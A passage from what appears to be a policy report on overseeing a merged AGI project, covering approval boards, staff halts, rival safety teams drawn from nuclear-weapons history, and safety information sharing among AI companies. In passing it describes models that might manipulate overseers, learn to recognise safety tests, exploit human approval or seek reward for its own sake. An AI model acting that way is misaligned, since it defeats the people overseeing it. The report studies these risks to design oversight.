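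Inspectors general have more formal power. A 1978 law lets them see their agency's records, issue subpoenas and hear from whistleblowers, and they report to Congress twice a year. But the defence secretary can halt some of their investigations on national security grounds if Congress is notified. The president can dismiss them after giving Congress 30 days' notice. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 without that notice. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

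| Body | Who appoints it | Money and expertise | Access | Can it stop work? | Can it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | President and Senate | Own budget; nearly 3,000 staff | Can inspect any plant it licenses | Yes | Yes, apart from protected material |
| Reactor safeguards committee | The NRC | NRC budget; part-time specialists | Licence applications and safety studies | No | Yes, by law |
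| Nuclear weapons safety board | President and Senate | Own budget; about 110 staff | Whatever it needs, by law; much less in practice | No | Yes, apart from protected material |
| NASA safety panel | NASA's administrator | NASA budget; outside specialists | Depends on NASA | No | Yes |
| NASA technical authority | NASA | NASA budget; its own engineers | Full | Yes, unless the administrator overrules it | Mostly internal |
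| Pentagon test director | President and Senate | Pentagon budget; 30 civilian posts | All test data, by law | Can hold up full production by not reporting | Yes, with an unclassified version |
| JASON | Its own members | Fees for studies; academics | What the customer provides | No | Customer decides |
| Inspectors general | President and Senate in large departments | Separate line in agency budget; mostly auditors | All agency records, with security exceptions | No | Yes, with redactions |

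The law gives most of these bodies good access. Only the NRC can stop work without permission from the people it oversees, and it doesn't run the reactors.

### A board that must say yes

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board to oversee a centralised AGI project, modelled on the nuclear weapons safety board but with the power that Congress withheld from that board. The project would need the board's permission to continue at checkpoints before pre-training, after pre-training, before using a model internally, and before giving a model access to more systems, data or computing power. At each checkpoint the technical teams would present a safety case, and the project would have to wait if they could not make one.

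Reversible decisions, such as changing a reporting rule, would need a simple majority, and dangerous decisions would need a supermajority. Suppose that each of five members has an independent 30 percent chance of wrongly accepting an unsafe model. A simple majority of three or more would accept it 16 percent of the time, but a supermajority of four or more would do so only 3 percent of the time. The stricter rule helps much less if the members share a blind spot. If a misleading test fools all five in one case out of ten, at least 10 percent of unsafe models will pass under either rule.

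A separate risk team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at every checkpoint and forecast it several steps ahead, but would have no say in whether to proceed. Hastings-Woodhouse wants this separation because people who have to weigh a danger against other goals may let those goals influence their estimate of it. A 1983 report by the National Research Council had recommended keeping the task of estimating a danger distinct from deciding what to do about it, but did not recommend separating the staff because they might then talk to each other too little. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that drawback and proposes weekly meetings to reduce it. An internal audit team, perhaps under a special inspector general with technical staff, would check whether the project followed its own rules and look for ways its safety methods could fail.

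Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting one senior colleague on duty, who would avoid using the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever called the halt would have to justify it, perhaps within an hour. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people and finally the board. Toyota's factories similarly let any worker on the production line stop it.

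Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that a saboteur could abuse the power to call a halt, but false alarms would probably cause little delay. If each of 1,000 staff called one unnecessary halt every ten years and each halt lasted an hour, the project would lose about 100 hours a year, or just over 1 percent of its time. A saboteur could do more damage by calling halts repeatedly, but would soon attract attention.

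The dissent process follows the NRC's. A panel of three people with relevant expertise, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, reviews a technical disagreement, and the objector can appeal. The process is meant to resolve the dispute, whereas some agencies' dissent channels only ensure that leaders hear about it. Hastings-Woodhouse would let a representative argue the case so that the objector could stay anonymous, and suggests drawing panel members from the audit team.

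### How the design compares with the older bodies

The design's best feature is that nothing can go ahead unless the board approves it. When the nuclear weapons safety board lost its quorum, the plants kept working. But an AGI board without enough members could approve nothing, so a president who wanted faster progress would have a reason to fill its seats. Congress would have to define the supermajority as a share of all seats, including empty ones. Otherwise the president could leave seats empty until the remaining members agreed with him.

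The design is more vulnerable to disputes over jurisdiction. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board to technical safety and leave strategy to others so that it doesn't become too powerful, but admits that the line between the two isn't clear. The exclusion for atomic weapons is clearer, yet it already gives the Department of Energy grounds to withhold documents. An AGI project's managers could similarly call a training run a strategic matter because China was catching up. Congress could reduce this problem by letting the board decide what it needs to see and by automatically blocking the next checkpoint if the project refuses a request.

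Managers could also avoid the board's review, as the armed services may be doing with the Pentagon's test office. If the board had to approve only models above a certain amount of training compute, the project could stay below that threshold and make up the lost capability in later training. Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints on internal use and new permissions would prevent some of this, because a model that nobody may use is of little value. The compute threshold would still need regular revision.

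The internal teams would be weaker than the board. A risk team can estimate a high chance of disaster and still fail to persuade managers, as happened when NASA's engineers warned about foam. The Pentagon's cuts suggest that managers can also shrink such a team if its warnings become inconvenient. Sending the team's estimates to the board and congressional committees at the same time as to the project's leaders would at least make them harder to suppress.

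*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) also recommends that overseers talk to a project's researchers directly and constantly. Harris and Harris concluded from interviews with staff at AI companies and in government that some companies use policy teams to filter what officials hear. The Hanford case supports their recommendation, since the board learned of the problem from an engineer whom managers had already sidelined. The nuclear board's experience in 2026 shows that an agency can easily end such informal contact, for example by no longer inviting overseers to its safety calls.

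### Rules that the next official can withdraw

The main objection to all of these checks is that the people they restrain can remove them. An internal audit team or dissent channel may exist only by a director's order. The citizens' board that advises on the Hanford cleanup had given a local view for more than 30 years when the Department of Energy changed it unilaterally in August 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *'Highly disrespectful.' White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford* (2026). The department did not need anyone's permission to make the change. Its own *DOE Strengthens Hanford Advisory Board, Empowers Local Community* (2026) presents the change as a way to involve people who live closest to the site and to match practice elsewhere.

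Supporters of official oversight can argue that a check is much harder to remove if Congress writes it into statute, gives the overseers fixed terms and funds them separately. The history of the nuclear weapons safety board offers some support for this. In May 2018 the Department of Energy adopted an order limiting the board's access. Officials denied that they were changing their approach to safety and resisted the board's objections, according to Insurance Journal (2018). Congress then strengthened the statute and the department replaced the order, but an advisory group without a statute would probably have lost the dispute.

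But the correction took about 19 months, from May 2018 to December 2019, and the department returned to much the same position in 2026. A statute helps only if it is enforced soon after an official breaks it, and delay matters more in an AI project, whose models may improve greatly within a year, than in a nuclear plant that will run for decades.

Fixed terms have also become less protective. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that President Trump could dismiss Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without cause. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that the ruling overturned a 91-year-old precedent. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* explains that Congress can no longer protect members of independent agencies from dismissal if those agencies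 exercise executive power.

A board that could forbid the government to train a model would almost certainly exercise executive power, so the president might be able to fire its members at will, whatever terms Congress wrote into the law. A purely advisory board may fall outside the Supreme Court ruling that allowed the president to fire an FTC member, so Congress might have to choose between a board with power and one whose members are secure. The Court did not allow him to fire a Federal Reserve director in a decision the same day, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, but that exception probably would not extend to an AGI board.

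Controlling the project's money may be the better safeguard. Congress could forbid the project to spend money on a checkpointed activity until a full board had approved it. It could also fund the board through a separate appropriation and require a minimum number of staff. Officials who went ahead without approval would be spending money illegally, which is riskier for them than ignoring a letter. The president could still replace the members with more compliant ones, but the Senate would have to confirm them. The law would need to bar acting members, who could otherwise vote without confirmation.

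Harris and Harris conclude that oversight has to exist well before anyone needs it, because checks take time to build and slow a project down, and secrecy limits how many people can take part. The leaders of a project already in a race would have little patience for a new board, and by then they would have more influence over what Congress agreed to.

### Who would be left to do the reviewing

Even a well-protected board needs people who understand frontier models. Hastings-Woodhouse expects the project to absorb many or most of the companies' staff, and suggests finding board members in the government's AI testing centre, defence testing agencies and non-profits such as METR. General machine learning experts may not be good substitutes, since most of the 111 AI experts in a survey Hastings-Woodhouse cites had not heard of some basic concepts in catastrophic risk.

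The board would need staff as well as members. The nuclear weapons safety board employs about 110 people. An AGI board of that size would equal 18 percent of the roughly 600 people worldwide who worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025. Many of those 600 could not easily get an American clearance, and others would already be working for the project. The board could start with fewer people, but four or five experts could not check the work of several thousand researchers and their AI systems.

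Nuclear oversight had the advantage that engineers could become experts without working on weapons, because universities taught reactor physics and civilian companies ran reactors. The government also kept two competing weapons laboratories. If one project did all frontier AI pre-training, almost nobody outside it would have recent experience of the work. An overseer who left the project at the start would know less about its current methods each year.

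Researchers from the project could spend two years with the board and then return, which would keep the overseers' knowledge current. But they would be judging former colleagues and future managers, and they would bring the project's assumptions with them. Barring them from returning would make them more independent, but few people would accept the job if the project was the only employer that could use their skills.

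Academics serving part-time on the board would be more independent. The reactor safeguards committee and JASON both relied on people with careers elsewhere, who could disagree with an agency without risking their living. For this to work in AI, the government would have to give universities enough computing power to do serious safety research, and give academics with security clearances regular access to the project's models. The board could also borrow experts from allied institutes, if the government was willing to share secrets with them.

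The board could use AI systems for some of the reviewing, but the most capable ones would belong to the project and could have the same faults as the models under review. Separately trained models would be safer reviewers, even if somewhat weaker, as long as the board's own staff chose and tested them.

The board should recruit all these people before a merger, while companies, non-profits and universities still employ experts who have never worked for the project. Afterwards it would be hiring mostly from the organisation it was supposed to check.

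## Rival teams inside a single program

A merged project could also create its own critics by having two teams do the same kind of work and check each other's results. The United States has done this with nuclear weapons since 1952, when it opened a second design laboratory at Livermore, California, to rival the original one at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Both belong to one secret program and answer to one department. Their record suggests that rivalry can last for decades under a single owner but catches some kinds of mistakes much better than others.

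### Parallel routes to the first bombs

The Manhattan Project pursued rival methods within a single program. It built plants to enrich uranium in three ways, using magnets, porous barriers and heat, and it made plutonium in reactors. None of the uranium methods displaced the others. By 1945 they had become stages of one process, in which the heat plant enriched uranium slightly and passed it to the barrier plant, which supplied the magnet plant.

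The project almost didn't use the heat method. Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the Navy, had developed it outside the Army-run project, whose leaders had looked at it and passed it over. They built a plant only in mid-1944, after Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, learned how much progress Abelson had made. If the project had controlled all American work on uranium, it might well have stopped Abelson's.

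Los Alamos also worked on two bomb designs, which the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) calls the original nuclear design competition. The favourite used a gun barrel to fire one piece of nuclear material into another. The alternative, implosion, used explosives to squeeze plutonium from all sides, and it had a small team and many doubters. In 1944, measurements showed that plutonium from reactors gave off too many neutrons for the gun design to work. Oppenheimer could reorganise the laboratory around implosion because a team had already spent a year on it. So a single manager can keep an unpopular option alive, at least with a wartime budget and a measurement that is hard to dispute.

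### How Livermore became a rival

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the physicist Edward Teller wanted a hydrogen bomb and thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly, so he lobbied for a second laboratory. The Atomic Energy Commission, which owned Los Alamos, resisted until the Air Force took Teller's side in late 1951, according to Science & Technology Review's *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (1998).

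The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe Livermore as a deliberate competitor to Los Alamos that would also reduce the risk of groupthink and blind spots. But according to Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, the first plan had Livermore mainly taking measurements for Los Alamos. The Atomic Energy Commission stopped resisting a second weapons laboratory partly because a site and staff were already available. The physicist Ernest Lawrence had taken over a disused naval air station for a giant particle accelerator, which later failed, and young physicists from his Berkeley laboratory had run a successful experiment at a Los Alamos test. Livermore opened in September 1952 with 123 staff and a projected budget of $600,000.

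Livermore's early designs failed. Tri-Valley CAREs' *Before Above-Ground Testing Was Banned* (2025) lists three fizzles, two in 1953 and one in 1954, before a first success in March 1955. The National Academies take the first failures as a sign that Livermore was trying something new. Hacker adds that the designers were novices reworking ideas that Los Alamos had bypassed. The government kept funding the lab despite the failures, and by 1954 the lab had well over 1,000 staff and a budget of $14 million.

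The investment led to smaller warheads. In 1956 Teller promised the Navy a one-megaton warhead that would fit on a submarine's missile and be less than a tenth the size of any existing weapon that powerful. The Navy deployed Livermore's design four years later (Bartman, 2023, *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*). It is less clear that rivalry sped up the hydrogen bomb itself, according to historians cited in Washington Monthly. Los Alamos tested the first one in November 1952, when Livermore had been open for two months.

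The Soviet Union opened its own second weapons laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70, in 1955, and staffed it largely with people from the first. The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that by 1962 the two laboratories had prepared similar large devices for testing. He expected the fallout from each test to kill people and tried to get one cancelled, but both went ahead. A rival team working on dangerous technology can add a second hazard while giving its sponsor very little new information.

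### How the laboratories review each other

For most of the Cold War, the laboratories exploded their designs to learn whether they worked. In *Field Testing*, Campbell, Diven and colleagues considered an actual detonation necessary to verify the theory behind a weapon. The United States conducted 1,032 tests before it stopped in 1992. Reviews between the laboratories were rare and informal, but in one important review Los Alamos showed that an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, which Livermore had begun developing, was infeasible.

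Without test explosions, the laboratories depend much more on each other. The National Academies describe an annual review, begun in 2008, in which a team at one laboratory assesses the other's weapons using its own methods and computer models. The team reports only to the director who asked for the review, and no funding depends on the result. The laboratories share a supercomputer, but Bartman reports that they deliberately keep their simulation codes separate. Both laboratories trust an answer more if two codes with different assumptions produce it, and they look for the reason if the answers differ. They settled in this way some long-standing disagreements about how plutonium behaves.

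The National Academies concluded that this independence probably justifies its extra cost, but found few cases in which a review had led to a major change of course. They suggested that the designers are usually right and often find their own mistakes while preparing for a review. They also found no clear case of a review missing a problem, but without test explosions, a fault that both laboratories missed might leave no trace. Many of the other favourable accounts come from the laboratories themselves.

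Two of the most striking successes came from people outside Los Alamos and Livermore. A British reviewer who had not worked on weapons systems found a mathematical error in a safety signal that reviewers at Sandia, a third laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of warheads, had missed. Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed for years about how much the ageing of plutonium mattered, and someone with experience of nuclear fuel but not weapons suggested a better way to study it. Both laboratories adopted the method, which shows that two teams of weapons designers can disagree on many points and still lack the same piece of knowledge.

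Rivalry has also produced false alarms and lasting resentment. According to Washington Monthly, Livermore wrongly judged Los Alamos's W88 warhead unsafe and advised against building it. In a mid-2000s contest to design a replacement warhead, each team criticised the other's design at a large meeting, in front of the officials who would choose between them. The criticism improved both designs but left the laboratories bitter and distrustful of the agency that ran the contest. The National Academies recommended letting competitors answer technical criticisms before anyone presents the designs to customers. This is hard to get right because wanting to win the contract gives reviewers more reason to look for faults but also makes them harder to believe.

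The antagonism helps outsiders, though. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who studies the laboratories, told Washington Monthly that the best way to learn what is wrong with a facility at one laboratory is to ask people at the other. Outsiders would not have this source if a classified program had only one laboratory.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 Teller feared that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei and start a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, soon found that Teller had not accounted for how quickly the hot gas would radiate away its energy.

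Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a secret Los Alamos report of August 1946. Fusion can spread through the air only if it releases energy faster than radiation carries it away. They assumed that nitrogen was far more reactive than they believed, and energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at roughly 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains. No bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to that temperature.

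This is internal review at its best, because someone had asked the right question and colleagues could answer it with conservative assumptions that overstated the chance of disaster. But the report came out a year after the first nuclear explosion, so the decision to go ahead relied on earlier and rougher work. The person who had raised the fear was also one of the report's three authors. The report acknowledged that the argument was complex, lacked a satisfactory experimental basis and needed more study, but secrecy prevented anyone outside the project from providing it.

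### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 Los Alamos tested a hydrogen bomb, in a shot named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15. About 40 percent of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-6, which produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers treated as almost inert. But a fast neutron can break lithium-7 into tritium, helium and another neutron. The extra tritium fused, and the extra neutrons split more of the bomb's uranium.

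Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of the boat's 23 crew members died that September. The wind and the weather forecast contributed, but the yield made the disaster much worse.

Richard Rhodes explains in his history *Dark Sun* (1995) that the Los Alamos group that had measured lithium's reactions used a technique that missed this one. Anyone who repeated the calculation with the same measurements would have got the same wrong answer. The mistake also affected a second Los Alamos design, which contained even more lithium-7. Its original forecast was about 4 megatons, but it produced 11 when it was tested later that month.

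Livermore had been open for 18 months but did not prevent the Bravo error. It was preparing its own device for the same test series, and that device yielded about 110 kilotons, roughly a tenth of what its designers expected. A second team could have caught the error only by measuring lithium-7 with a different technique, or by asking what would happen if the supposedly inert material reacted. Two AI safety teams could make the same kind of mistake if both relied on the same test and a model had learned to recognise it.

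### What keeps a rivalry real

Five conditions seem to have made Livermore a real competitor, and most of them have weakened.

| Condition | Los Alamos and Livermore | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate leaders | Each laboratory has its own director | Both directors answer to one department |
| Separate budgets | Each has its own money and staff | Merging them would save money |
| Different methods | They use separate codes and models of plutonium | Officials encourage them to share codes and analysis |
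| Separate careers | Staff could succeed by outdoing the other laboratory | Many staff and managers now move between the two |
| A customer with a choice | The armed services could choose either laboratory's warhead | There has been no full design competition since 1992 |

The two design laboratories did not need separate employers to be rivals, since the University of California managed both for decades. Separate management below that level seems to have mattered more. During the Cold War, Sandia's sites in New Mexico and California each worked with one of the design laboratories, and the California staff took pride in doing things differently. Their work is now a single program across both sites. Sandia also has an internal assessment team, whose members serve for up to three years and report to the laboratory's director. The team costs far less than a second laboratory, but all its members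 come from Sandia.

Some members of a government task force also privately favoured merging the design laboratories, according to Washington Monthly, which expected that a merger would close Livermore. But Livermore has had powerful supporters. *Warhead politics* (Francis, 1995) lists military demand and congressional support for competition among the forces that shaped both laboratories. An AGI project sponsored only by the White House could lose its second team as soon as the president's advisers decided that the team was wasteful.

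Francis also describes an informal rule against duplicating the other laboratory's work. Such a rule creates variety, because each team has to find something different to do. But it also means fewer people work on the same problem, and they are the people best able to spot each other's mistakes. An AI project would need some deliberate overlap, especially on the tests used to decide whether a model is safe.

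Competing teams also work toward whatever their customer rewards. The Navy chose Livermore because it promised a small, powerful warhead, and most of the 50 or more Cold War competitions were about building better weapons. If AI teams competed to produce the most capable model, they could recreate inside the project the race that a merger was supposed to end. A safety team needs a customer that rewards it for finding faults, such as an oversight board whose approval each model needs.

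### Rival safety teams in an AI project

In the government project that Hastings-Woodhouse designed, each safety agenda would have its own team. The teams would meet regularly to discuss results and could merge if one direction looked especially promising. This arrangement provides different methods but not the other four conditions. One head of safety could set every team's budget and decide every promotion. Allowing mergers is also risky, because a manager who had merged the bomb design teams at Los Alamos in 1943 would probably have kept the gun design.

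The project could protect unpopular agendas by giving each a fixed-term budget that the head of safety could not reallocate. Reviewers should not compete for the same money as the team they review. They should also collect their own data and write their own tests, since checking another team's reasoning would not have revealed the lithium error. Some reviewers should come from outside the field, even though they would take longer to clear and train.

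Rival teams would use scarce staff. Suppose one pooled team would miss 10 percent of dangerous flaws, and splitting it in two would leave each half missing 20 percent. If a quarter of each team's misses come from shared blind spots and the rest are independent, about 7 percent of flaws get past both teams, so the split is worthwhile. If half come from shared blind spots, 11 percent get past both, and the pooled team would be better. The break-even point is about 44 percent. A split therefore makes sense only if the project can keep the teams thinking independently.

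A second team needs little extra compute if both teams study the same base model. In the earlier example of three merging companies, giving the second team its own model lineage would take almost a third of all research compute.

Rivalry would probably be harder to make work in AI than the nuclear comparison suggests. Los Alamos and Livermore could settle a disagreement with a test detonation, and a failed test did little harm beyond embarrassing the laboratory. There is no equivalent test of whether an AI system more capable than people will stay under control. AI reviewers are closer to the position of the laboratories after nuclear testing stopped in 1992, but they don't have a thousand earlier tests to learn from.

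A new rival team in an AGI project would also have less time. Livermore needed two and a half years to produce a design that worked, and an AGI project might finish before a new team became competent. A government that wanted internal competition would do better to keep at least two of the merging companies' teams intact, with their own leaders, models and methods, than to combine everyone and try to create a rival later.

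## Sharing safety work among separate developers

Much of the safety benefit expected from a merger comes from shared information, which companies can exchange without having the same owner. A researcher at one company could learn which methods had failed at another, run every company's tests on a new model and hear about a competitor's accident within days. Sharing information would not end duplicated pre-training or lengthen the leading developer's lead over China. But the compute a merger frees would help safety only if the merged company reserved it for safety work, and separate companies could reserve more of their own compute.

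### What developers already exchange

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading AI companies set up in July 2023, runs the main private channel for sharing safety work. Its director, Meserole (2026), lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement the members signed in March 2025 to exchange information. They share weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, and threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models. They also share signs that a model could help cause large-scale harm, for example by designing biological weapons or acting autonomously.

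Each company in the Frontier Model Forum decides what to share. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the exchange as voluntary and says the companies' experts and lawyers helped set its limits. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, better safety procedures and information about security flaws. Outsiders can't easily check how well this works because the full agreement isn't public. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment in an online discussion, also points out that nobody outside the Forum knows how it would enforce the agreement, if at all.

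The intrusions of 2026 suggest that sharing through the Forum has limits. Anthropic searched its test records only after OpenAI's public disclosure, so any earlier private warning through the Forum had not prompted a search. A company may be more embarrassed to reveal its own accident than a jailbreak, which attackers will probably discover anyway. Meserole's list also omits SpaceXAI, whose xAI models come from one of the developers with a failing safety grade.

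Published work also reaches companies outside the Forum. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that publishing safety methods and risk analyses starts a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy good practices to attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. After a few recruits do this, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Amodei is not a neutral source, and critics of Davidson and Hadshar saw no such race. But safety researchers are scarce, so recruitment is a believable reason for one company to copy another.

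### Joint papers

Researchers at rival companies sometimes write papers together. In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The paper gives a mathematical account of why traits spread through a model during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards the model for good results. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work on every task, such as seeking reward for its own sake. Each company can check that prediction against its own training runs without showing them to anyone.

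Sharing a method has more consequences than sharing a theory. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei and Jan Leike, wanted to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down, so they trained the systems by showing people two examples of behaviour and asking which was better. OpenAI later used the technique to make ChatGPT follow instructions, and other developers adopted it too. This joint safety research helped make chatbots commercially valuable, which helped start the race that many safety researchers now want to slow. It also gave the industry a common weakness, because models that learn from human approval can learn to make mistakes people don't notice.

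Companies therefore have two reasons to hold back a safety method. It may improve a competitor's products, and explaining it may reveal how their own models work. The comment on the Forum suggests that company lawyers might let researchers share a paper privately with other laboratories even when they would not let them publish it. Private sharing would help the companies' own researchers, but academics could not check the paper for errors. Companies should therefore publish whatever does not help attackers or reveal much about capabilities.

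### A jointly funded institute

Companies could also pay for an institute that does safety research for all of them. In 2023 the Forum's founding companies and several philanthropists tried something similar on a small scale, putting more than $10 million into a fund for outside safety researchers. Anthropic spent almost a thousand times as much on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026.

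More ambitious proposals are modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) considers an international safety project with plenty of compute and access to advanced models. It warns that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies building those models, and that the companies might refuse access for security reasons. Some people use "CERN for AI" to mean a project that builds frontier models itself. Such a project would consolidate frontier AI development if governments also stopped everyone else from building these models.

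A shared institute could make a difference without being huge. In the earlier example, three companies each had 100 units of research compute and together used 18 for safety. If each moved five units from capability research to a shared institute, total safety compute would rise to 33, an increase of 83 percent, and capability research would lose only about 5 percent. Each company would prefer that the others contribute, so a government might have to collect the contributions. If they were voluntary, a company could also withdraw when the institute published something embarrassing.

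Physicists have shown that teams can share equipment and still check each other's results independently. In 2011 a team called OPERA, at an Italian laboratory, reported that neutrinos sent from CERN had arrived about 60 billionths of a second earlier than light would have. Another team at the laboratory measured neutrinos from CERN with its own detector and found no such effect. OPERA's team traced its result largely to a badly connected fibre-optic cable. An AI institute could similarly give rival teams the same computers and models but have each team build its own tests. It would need models from several developers, because teams that study only one model can't tell whether other models share its faults.

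### Accident reports in aviation and nuclear power

California and the European Union require developers to report serious incidents to officials. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this reporting, which usually goes one way from a company to an authority, from sharing information among companies. Other developers are warned by these reports only if the authority passes the information on. California keeps individual reports confidential and plans to publish anonymised summaries from 2027. These summaries may be too vague and come too late to help another developer find the same fault.

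Failing to share safety warnings between companies can be deadly. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident at the same place. United had warned its own pilots about the confusing approach, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

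The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, invited pilots to report near misses. Few pilots trusted the agency, because it could also punish them. In 1976 it had NASA collect the reports instead, and NASA removes names before sharing them. The FAA normally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report within ten days, but not for crimes or deliberate violations. NASA has received more than two million reports. They are good evidence that a hazard exists, but they don't reliably show how common it is, because people choose what to report.

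Airlines and the FAA later pooled more of their safety data and chose improvements together. Their joint safety team reported that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. Better aircraft and cockpit warning systems contributed too, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from sharing.

The nuclear industry had a similar failure. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and escaped damage. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to send operators clearer instructions, but the warning had not reached Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania by March 1979, when operators there made much the same mistake in a reactor from the same manufacturer and part of the core melted.

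Within months the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects each plant about every two years with teams that include staff from other companies' plants. INPO keeps its ratings from the public but tells the companies' chief executives how each plant compares. Poor ratings can also raise a plant's insurance costs. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to roughly one a year in the early 1990s. Regulators tightened their rules over the same period, so INPO was responsible for only part of the drop.

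INPO is backed by a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. For years INPO pressed the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to run it better, with little success. In 1987 the commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. Both bodies could still miss problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin lining. Years of routine inspections had missed the damage, and the workers found it during an inspection that the commission had requested after cracks were found at another plant.

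An AI reporting system could copy NASA's role in aviation by having a neutral body collect reports and alert every developer. Anonymity would be harder to protect than it is among thousands of airline pilots, because there are so few frontier developers that competitors could often guess whose model had failed. A report of an AI incident can also reveal how an unreleased model works, whereas a report of a near miss between aircraft rarely reveals an airline's commercial secrets. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) wants clearer legal protection for companies that share information, and recommends learning from cybersecurity, where firms have more experience of exchanging warnings. The protection should cover the report but not the conduct it describes, because otherwise a company could escape liability by reporting itself.

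### Common rules and outside tests

In September 2026 the leading companies began to describe a more formal arrangement. The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* that OpenAI had announced the plan. The talks began before Amodei publicly called for coordination that month, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* (The Information). The companies would call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and model it on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

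FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the industry, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it and approves most of its rules. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the AI companies intend to start their group without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its authority would then resemble that of FINRA without the commission, or of INPO without a regulator that can close a plant. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself and notes that Amodei wants to slow a race his own company is winning.

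The White House accord, which has no penalties, has the same weakness. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the signatories promised internal controls, audits and board oversight.

Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not enough, because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. On 30 November he proposed five elements for a law, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

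- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents, giving sensitive details only to evaluators or regulators.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
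- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. It might include a waiting period before a much more capable model could help to build its successors.
- The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Government safety rules that apply to every company would give supporters of a merger the common threshold they want while leaving several companies with their own staff, models and methods. Because the rules would cover training and internal use, testers could also object before a model is released, when competitors can't see the model. The main danger for independent checks is that every company would have to pass the same official tests and might stop looking for problems those tests miss. The government could reduce this danger by licensing several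 testing organisations and requiring each to design its own tests.

Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan. It waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving future models, and it postponed training its next model from November to January to work on security and alignment. Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary period may be so much shorter because a company that waits alone falls behind its competitors.

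Congress would have to pass the law and probably overcome a veto. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything Congress passes on AI. Another academic, Shobita Parthasarathy, thought some Republicans might now support safety legislation.

### When cooperation breaks competition law

Competitors who agree to slow down agree to improve their products more slowly, and competition law exists largely to prevent such agreements. The consumer lawsuit of 18 September 2026, brought on behalf of subscribers across the country, relies on this principle. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the companies coordinated mainly on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on slowing down and Altman, Musk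 and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it.

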